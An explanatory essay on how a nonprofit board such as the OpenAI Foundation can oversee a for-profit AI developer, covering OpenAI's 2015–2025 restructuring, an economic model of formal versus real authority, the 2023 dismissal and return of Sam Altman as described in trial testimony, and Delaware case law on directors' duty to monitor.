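# What resources a nonprofit board needs to oversee a for-profit AI developer

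## How a nonprofit comes to control an AI company

A nonprofit board is the group of directors who govern a charity. Some charities control businesses, and one, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, a leading developer of artificial intelligence and the maker of ChatGPT. The foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, which builds and sells the AI, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. These legal rights to decide are formal powers. To use them with good judgement, directors also need oversight capacity, which means information, staff, expertise, time and money.

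### Charities, their directors and their supervisors

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person, like a company, so it can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court. But it has no owners. OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015, part of its filing with California's charity registry (2017), set up "a non-stock corporation", which is one that issues no shares. Such an organisation may earn a large surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who run it. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that federal tax law also requires a tax-exempt charity in Delaware to commit its remaining assets to another charity, or to a government for public purposes, should it ever dissolve.

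A nonprofit's directors owe it fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide attentively, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. Directors of ordinary companies also owe duties of care and loyalty, but shareholders are the beneficiaries. Aprill and colleagues write that a charity's directors owe these duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes.

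The wording of the purpose therefore matters a good deal. Aprill and colleagues quote a certificate that commits OpenAI to "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the public's benefit. By 2025 the argument centered on different wording, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which is quoted in *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people can. A director who voted for a product to please investors, while believing it would harm the public, would breach the duty of loyalty to the purpose.

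Someone must be able to challenge such a breach. A company's shareholders can vote the directors out, sell their shares, or sue on the company's behalf. Humanity has none of these options, so state law gives the role to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. OpenAI's charity answers to two attorneys general because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) notes that this covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets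 in California.

Regulators cannot watch the charity closely. Aprill and colleagues warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively. Private lawsuits have not made up for this so far. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Most of the routine checking falls to the charity's own board.

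### Ways for a charity to control a business

The simplest way for a nonprofit to control an AI company is to own most of the voting shares and elect the directors. This is awkward for a company that needs a lot of outside capital, because each new investor reduces the nonprofit's share. Other legal structures separate control from ownership. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business, while the limited partners supply money and stay out of management. A nonprofit that controls the general partner therefore controls the business, however small its stake. In a corporation, a special class of shares can carry the right to appoint directors. A charter can also require the nonprofit's written approval for specified actions.

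These arrangements give a charity different degrees of control. A charity that controls the general partner can make business decisions itself. If it has appointment rights, it chooses the people who make those decisions and can replace them if they decide badly. If it has an approval right, it can reject a proposal, but only after someone submits it. A board that is less involved in daily decisions depends more on other people to report them.

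The company a nonprofit controls may be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the PBC as a form that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Anthropic, a rival developer, is also a PBC.

On its own, a public benefit corporation (PBC) protects its purpose less than the name suggests. Directors of a Delaware PBC have no duty to put the purpose first unless the certificate of incorporation adds one, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter of May 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds that Delaware does not require PBCs to report publicly on their purpose, and that only shareholders have any recourse if a PBC grossly disregards it. Shareholders are the least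 likely to object when a company puts profit first. Control by a charity changes this, because the charity's directors do owe a duty to the purpose and an attorney general can enforce it.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its board later concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the work, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. According to Aprill and colleagues, the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit entities through a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned and controlled. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes. It also managed OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft had a minority share.

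OpenAI's investors accepted a cap on their returns, and profit above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit itself held only about 2 percent of the equity, according to a 2023 press report cited in *Not For Private Gain*. It controlled the company through its position as manager, and in November 2023 it used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

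In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit's control, and on 9 October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review. OpenAI (2024) made its case that December in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Under the plan, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer oversee the company. It would become a shareholder with a better income and would hire "a leadership team and staff" for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain read this as leaving the nonprofit with no more say than any minority shareholder.

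Opponents argued that the plan was unlawful as well as unwise. In the open letter of April 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that giving up control over how AGI is developed would therefore violate the duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the company would still become a PBC and remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense for a world with one dominant AGI effort but not for one with many. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, attributed the decision on control to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Jennings's office later wrote of its own "engagement and prompting". On 15 May OpenAI (2025) confirmed in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit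 would control the PBC and hold a significant share of it.

That left a dispute over how much the nonprofit's control would matter. Not For Private Gain observed that the old company's operating agreement had put the charitable mission above all else, whereas the directors of an ordinary PBC may trade it off against profit. The final terms partly addressed this objection by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. The usual balancing applies to other business. Not For Private Gain criticized the terms for not explicitly extending the stricter rule to matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

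The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. California had signed its Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI the day before, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection; together these are known as the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and a "significant downgrade" from the control the nonprofit had held since 2019. Both judgements are fair. The nonprofit no longer manages the business, but it selects the people who oversee the managers and keeps a veto in one area.

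### The arrangement since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, is at the top of the structure. It has eleven directors, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, and nine of them also sit on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation and the company have the same mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

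The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through separate shares, the Class N stock; its 26 percent holding alone would not let it elect a board. The Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written consent for certain actions, such as changing its mission or creating other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation has these powers only as long as it keeps the stock. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give it up.

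Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote was unlikely to succeed against the Foundation's wishes in October 2025, when the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares. If every share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support the removal, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. Removal would become easier if sales of new shares diluted the Foundation's stake.

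The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the veto over safety. It reviews how the whole enterprise develops and releases its models, and it can require extra precautions or halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on OpenAI Group's board but attends as an observer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), as a second director with this observer role. He also joined the SSC.

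The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the charity, so on it, members act as directors of a nonprofit, with a duty to the mission and none to investors. Not For Private Gain notes that an attorney general could, in principle, step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But because the SSC is not part of OpenAI Group, it needs a contract to bind the company, and the restructuring agreements provide for one. The company also has the engineers, the test results and the models, so the committee has to get nearly everything it needs to know from another corporation.

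A stock market listing could unsettle this structure, but none has taken place. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential listing papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as O'Brien reported. By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The latest target is the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

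When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the arrangement in September, the Foundation still held its Class N stock and OpenAI Group had not amended its charter. The review asked OpenAI to confirm that the stock's powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The terms don't require the Foundation to give up either when shares begin to trade. Removing the stock's powers would require the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Whether the stock keeps its powers therefore depends largely on how the Foundation's directors would respond to a request from the company to remove them, and most of those directors also serve the company.

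### Four resources that legal powers do not supply

The Foundation has formal powers to appoint, remove, approve and halt, but a board could hold all of them without being able to tell when to use them. To judge that, it also needs information, staff, expertise and money. A right to halt a release doesn't help directors who learn of the danger after the release. Staff, including lawyers, do the days of reading and questioning that have to come before a decision. Directors need expertise to interpret test results, which a legal right to vote on whether a model is safe doesn't give them. They also need their own money, because permission to hire an outside investigator is of little use if the company under investigation has to approve the fee.

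## Why formal power is not enough: the theory, and OpenAI's board in 2023

People who hold the right to decide often leave the decision to someone else. The sociologist Max Weber observed that officials can control a bureaucracy without owning any of it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), builds a mathematical model on his idea. It distinguishes formal authority (or formal power), which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A company's shareholders, for example, have formal authority over its board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

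Jill Horwitz, a scholar of nonprofit law, raised the same problem about OpenAI's plans in Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (May 2025). She asked how the charitable purpose could keep controlling the company if the nonprofit only appointed people and decided "whether to go public". OpenAI's directors had already learned how much formal authority can differ from real authority in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and took him back within five days.

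### How an overseer loses control

The model has an overseer and a manager. Aghion and Tirole's first example is a board of directors and its management. The overseer has the right to choose one project from several, and the manager studies the projects and recommends one. At first the projects all look the same to both parties, and some would do real harm, so neither will pick at random. Both then put effort into finding out what each project would bring. The overseer learns this with probability E and the manager with probability e.

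An informed overseer chooses the project it likes best and gains B. If only the manager is informed, the manager recommends the project that suits management, and the overseer accepts it, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The overseer then gains, on average, only a share α of B. If both remain ignorant, they do nothing and gain nothing. The overseer's expected gain is therefore:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

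The last term, g(E), is the overseer's cost of becoming informed. The share α measures how well the two sides' aims agree. In the simplest version of the model, it is the probability that both prefer the same project.

The middle term covers the cases in which real authority passes to the manager. The overseer still has the right to refuse the manager's proposal but no good reason to do so, and it "rubber-stamps" the proposal. Overseers often do this when they have too many responsibilities or must decide in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. In these terms, oversight capacity is anything that makes a high E easier to achieve.

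### When closer oversight pays

Closer oversight takes more effort from the overseer and may also lead management to try less hard. A manager gains from studying the projects only if the overseer accepts the resulting recommendation. A better-informed overseer overrules the manager more often, which gives the manager less reason to prepare a good proposal.

The following example uses invented numbers. A board gains B = 100 from its best choice. It raises its chance of learning enough to judge from 10 percent to 60 percent. Management's effort starts at e = 0.9 and may or may not fall. The gains exclude the board's own costs.

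| Agreement of aims (α) | Board informed (E) | Management informed (e) | Board's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 42.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 74.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 69.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 86.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 94.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 82.8 |

With α = 0.4, closer oversight raises the board's gain from 42.4 to 69.6 even though it discourages management, so it is worthwhile if the extra checking costs less than 27.2. With α = 0.95, it lowers the gain from 86.95 to 82.8, even before subtracting the cost of checking. The board already trusted management's choices with good reason, so it learned little of use and lost some of management's effort. With these numbers, closer oversight raises the gain only when α is below about 0.88.

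For each unit of a small increase in E, the board gains (1 − αe)·B directly, but it loses (1 − E)·α·B for each unit by which e falls. A higher α reduces the gain and increases the loss. More oversight therefore helps most where the board has most reason to distrust management's choice, and it can do harm where the two sides want nearly the same thing and the board relies on management's ideas.

Nobody has measured α for a charity and its AI company, and it surely varies from one decision to the next. The Foundation and the company may agree closely about which office to rent but much less about whether to delay a profitable model for another month of testing. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that in ordinary firms, the overseer should keep decisions that matter greatly to it and on which it cannot trust the manager, and delegate those that matter mainly to the manager.

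The discouragement effect applies to the search for good ideas, not to checks for known misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking improves behavior. Much safety oversight is monitoring of this kind. For example, a board can check whether the company ran the tests it promised without reducing an honest manager's initiative.

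The basic model leaves out disasters, because it assumes that management's preferred project is worth at least something to the overseer on average. The release of a dangerous AI model might not be. Suppose, again for illustration, that α is −2, so that management's choice would lose the board twice what the best choice would gain. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, a board that rubber-stamps whatever it cannot assess expects to lose 152, while one that refuses whatever it cannot assess expects to gain 10. Raising E to 0.6 increases that gain to 60. Information is still valuable, but now because it lets the board approve good projects that it would otherwise have to block.

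Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that an ignorant overseer can also withhold approval until the manager provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. The evidence must be what they call hard information, meaning that the overseer can verify it. A manager's assurance that a model is safe is soft information, and a board without its own experts may be unable to tell hard information from soft.

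### Why a chief executive may tell the board less

So far the model has assumed that the overseer and the manager each do their own research. In practice a board learns most of what it knows from managers, who choose what to pass on. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to cover this. Telling the overseer something useful makes its inquiries easier and so raises E. The manager then loses some decisions, but an informed overseer's choices still give the manager a share β of the best possible outcome for management. If the overseer has the right to overrule, the manager gains from sharing only when β is greater than e. A well-informed manager with e = 0.9 who expects only 40 percent of the best outcome from the board's choices will therefore keep quiet. In the basic version of the model, a manager whom the overseer cannot overrule doesn't lose any decisions by sharing.

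Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply this kind of reasoning to a corporate board's two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring how he or she runs the company. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also invites more interference. Independent directors interfere more, so the chief executive has a stronger reason to keep things from them. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with directors who are friendly to management, because they hear more. This conclusion holds for a single board that does both jobs. In countries where companies have a separate supervisory board, making that board more independent does not have the same drawback.

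A charity would do better to give its directors sources of information that do not depend on the chief executive's goodwill than to choose friendly directors. Friendly directors would hear more but act on less of it, and the charity's purpose most needs defending when it conflicts with what management wants. The two models also suggest that demanding more independence from directors without giving them such sources may leave them knowing less.

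### What OpenAI's directors did not know

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors, including Altman. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was the company's chief scientist. The other three, who did not work for the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

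Toner said in a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund under the company's name, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

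Toner repeated the ChatGPT story under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in The Verge that she was not surprised to learn of the launch from screenshots, because she was used to the board not being "very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she gave the launch as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

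Other former directors supported parts of this account. Shivon Zilis, who left the board in early 2023, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" that the launch happened without any word to them. Zilis has children with Musk and was called as a witness by his lawyers, so her evidence would carry little weight alone, but on this point it matches the testimony of Toner, who has no such tie. McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). She also told the court of growing doubts that the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

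Altman disputes Toner's recollection. At a United Nations conference in May 2024, he said that the company had called ChatGPT a low-key research preview and had not foreseen its success, and that he and the board had talked a good deal about plans for releasing models. That month in The Economist, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI had said earlier that year that putting the startup fund in Altman's name was a quick and temporary arrangement.

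These replies may well be true, but they do not remove the problem. If management considered the launch minor, then management decided what the board needed to hear, and it misjudged the most important product release in the company's history. An honest mistake leaves directors as uninformed as deliberate concealment would, but the difference matters for the theory. Adams and Ferreira predict that a chief executive will withhold information for fear of interference, which fits Toner's view of Altman's motives. If Altman simply failed to see that the launch was important, the episode shows that E was low but not why.

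The evidence about executives' dealings with each other was more serious. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". A board that talks mostly to the chief executive cannot discover this pattern, because it shows only when people compare what he told them.

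### How the board prepared its decision

The directors learned of the pattern from insiders. Toner testified that this began when Sutskever contacted her about Altman's honesty and candor. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he had already been considering replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The departure of several directors in 2023 gave him that majority.

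The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Both sides were now hiding information from each other, which is roughly what the models predict when each side expects the other to use what it learns.

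Because the memo was kept secret, its claims went largely unchecked. Sutskever wrote, for instance, that Altman had lost his earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also included the safety board episode without speaking to Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion was in dispute, and he testified that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. The memo suggested other people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion among directors about doing so. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said that it "didn't occur to" him.

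Murati later confirmed some of the memo's main points under oath. But she was the directors' single main source, and she reported to the man they were judging and had her own grievances against him. Sutskever said afterwards that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

The witness who called his fellow board members inexperienced was in an awkward position, having helped to remove Altman and then supported his return. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. His admissions about questions he did not ask are more reliable than his judgment of his colleagues, because they reflect badly on him.

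### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The public statement gave no examples of what he had concealed. Brockman lost his seat on the board. Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

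Altman and his supporters had an explanation for his removal before the board did. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board soon replaced Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. It also reports that Murati discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision to remove him.

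The directors also looked for a solution that did not involve Altman. According to Sutskever, they held a call over the weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and said the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

In a meeting with the board, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible as a statement about a charity's duty, because a nonprofit devoted to humanity's benefit need not keep a company alive in all circumstances. But employees who were about to lose their jobs and shares had little reason to support a board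 that took this view, and the directors had not explained why the danger was great enough to justify that outcome.

By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned, according to CBS News. Sutskever, who had signed the petition for Altman's return, also left the board. D'Angelo stayed and joined Taylor and Summers on a new board. Daily Journal reports that Altman told the jury he had accepted his dismissal, and that when the directors asked him back the next morning, he was so upset that he almost refused. He said he doubted that a lack of candor was the board's full reason for dismissing him.

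### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. The board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticized the directors for acting on a short timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

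Taylor relied on these findings when Toner's interview appeared. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and repeated that safety concerns had not driven the decision. That addresses a claim that Altman was releasing dangerous products, but Toner's complaint was mainly about what directors could know. A board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports has a safety problem, even if it has no specific unsafe product in mind. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that the directors were fulfilling their fiduciary duties by acting if they were worried that they could no longer supervise Altman or tell whether he was serving the charity's purposes.

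The review has limits as evidence. The new directors commissioned it after reinstating Altman, and OpenAI published only a short account of it. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the whole affair was that, in her view, the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

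The trial did not settle the matter either. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Taylor was among the witnesses. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took under two hours to decide unanimously that the claims fell outside a three-year time limit. Fortune explains that they therefore did not rule on the merits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach or whether Musk's own attempts to recruit OpenAI's staff should count against him.

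The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune, the judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The testimony about 2023 was given under oath and open to cross-examination, but no court has decided which version is true.

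### Did the board lack leverage instead?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the board was short of resources. The directors had enough information to reach a decision and the legal right to carry it out, which they did. Employees and investors then forced them to reverse the decision. On this view, the board lacked leverage, and a better-informed board with a larger staff would also have lost.

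OpenAI's employees held shares in a company reportedly valued at $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and colleagues observe in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the staff's protest letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit from that valuation. Microsoft could also offer the employees jobs, and they were free to accept because California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. The nonprofit's directors had nothing comparable to offer anyone. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control.

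The theory partly supports the skeptic too. In the basic model, the manager never has a reason to quit, because the overseer's choices always leave the manager at least as well off as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that a right to leave becomes important once the overseer's preferred choice could hurt the manager badly. Hundreds of employees were in that position because they expected the dismissal to wipe out the value of their shares, and a higher E does not change that.

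Yet some of the people who defeated the board had reasons other than money. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and still wanted him back. Robertson and colleagues report her testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not been transparent or followed a process that people could trust. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, signed the letter because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She testified, in the version published by SarkariForms, that Altman's return seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. The board might have won her over with a credible plan for keeping the company together.

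Two people cannot represent all 750 signers, and nobody knows how many signers felt as Campbell did. But the two accounts show that the board's leverage depended partly on whether employees believed the directors had good reasons and knew what they were doing.

The directors also misjudged how much leverage they had. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Aghion and Tirole describe a form of delegation in which the manager acts freely and the overseer can intervene afterwards, but only by doing a lot of damage. Such an overseer should intervene only when leaving things alone would do more harm. OpenAI's board was in much the same position, but besides lacking information about its chief executive, it did not know how much damage intervening would do. Had it known better how staff, executives and Microsoft would react, it might have prepared for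 longer or chosen a smaller step.

### What better resources could have changed

Documented evidence would probably have helped most. WilmerHale later spent about three months interviewing many people and comparing their accounts with a large body of documents, which the directors had not done. Lawyers working for the independent directors could have conducted a smaller inquiry before the vote. They could have checked Murati's claims against Lightcap's and Kwon's recollections, arranged for Altman to answer the accusations, and advised the directors on what they could safely publish. This might have produced a stronger case for dismissal, or persuaded the directors that a lesser measure was enough.

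The directors took seriously the risk that each interview in such an inquiry would make Altman more likely to hear of the plan and organize against it. A board that already has its own lawyers and established channels to staff can reduce this risk, because its questions are routine and do not signal a crisis. OpenAI's directors had to start asking questions when doing so was most dangerous, and they should have had these resources in place well before then.

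While Altman and Brockman were calling employees, the directors did not explain what the phrase about candor meant. A spokesperson could have given employees a reason to hesitate before signing the letter, but only if the board had supplied documented examples.

A succession plan might have changed the first weekend. The board's first interim chief executive wanted the previous one reinstated, and the second came from outside in the middle of a staff revolt. If a respected successor had agreed beforehand to stay and could have told staff that their jobs, research and shares were secure, fewer of them might have thought Microsoft was their only safe option. Toner's remark about destroying the company was the opposite of such an assurance. But even a good successor could have promised only what investors would fund.

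That dependence on investors is the part of the problem that no lawyer, spokesperson or dossier could have solved. The board could not stop employees from caring about their shares, and it could not replace Microsoft's money or computing power. Staff and information also cannot give directors the will to act. Aprill said in Axios that even with all the right rules, "it comes down to the board doing its duty", and that money is "very enticing".

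They could have made a larger difference earlier, when the board's disagreements with Altman were still small. Directors who had known about ChatGPT before its launch could have asked for a delay or a safety report, and it is hard to imagine hundreds of employees resigning over either. Because the board learned so much so late, its first serious use of power was to dismiss Altman, the step that employees and investors had the strongest reasons to resist.

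## What the law already requires of a board, and two boards that fell short

OpenAI's directors in 2023 could not tell how well the company's few safety processes worked. The duty to monitor, which is part of fiduciary duty, determines whether directors may lawfully stay that uninformed. Delaware's courts developed this duty in suits against the boards of ordinary companies. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, but the state's courts have not yet ruled on a charity that controls an AI company, so the closest guidance comes from cases about companies in health care, banking, ice cream and aircraft.

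### The duty to monitor

*Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006) traces the duty to a 1963 case about Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in that case that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers.

Allen (1996) took a stricter view in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Allen led Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide company disputes without a jury. Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees, had to pay roughly $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen, and the two sides settled, so Allen had to decide only whether the settlement was fair. He thought the directors would very probably have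 won at trial, because lawyers had told them the contracts were legal and the company had tightened its rules several times.

Allen nevertheless wrote, in a passage Holland quotes, that directors cannot consider themselves reasonably informed unless they make sure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely, accurate information about its performance and its compliance with the law. The settlement created a compliance committee of four directors, at least two of them from outside management, which had to meet at least four times a year.

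In *Stone v. Ritter* the Delaware Supreme Court approved Allen's approach and set out the test that still applies. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if:

- they utterly failed to set up any reporting or information system or controls; or
- they set up such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

Shareholders usually try to prove a conscious failure by pointing to "red flags", warnings that the directors received and ignored. Whichever ground they choose, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

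### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Most claims fail because shareholders cannot prove what the directors knew. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and large companies commonly adopt such a clause. But a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, and the court in *Stone* classed consciously disregarding a duty as disloyalty. A shareholder seeking damages therefore has to prove more than that the directors were slow or too trusting.

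Procedure makes this even harder. A claim for harm to a company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. To sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), a shareholder must either ask the board to act or give specific facts suggesting that the board could not judge the matter impartially. The shareholder must find those facts before gaining any right to question witnesses.

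The directors in *Stone* ran AmSouth, the parent company of a bank with about 600 branches. AmSouth and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had failed to report suspicious transactions, including some by two men who ran a Ponzi scheme through the bank's accounts. A federal agency found that the bank's program against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won the shareholders' lawsuit. The bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, whose head briefed the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the program every quarter. Holland held that the directors had exercised oversight by relying on these reports, and faulted the shareholders for trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

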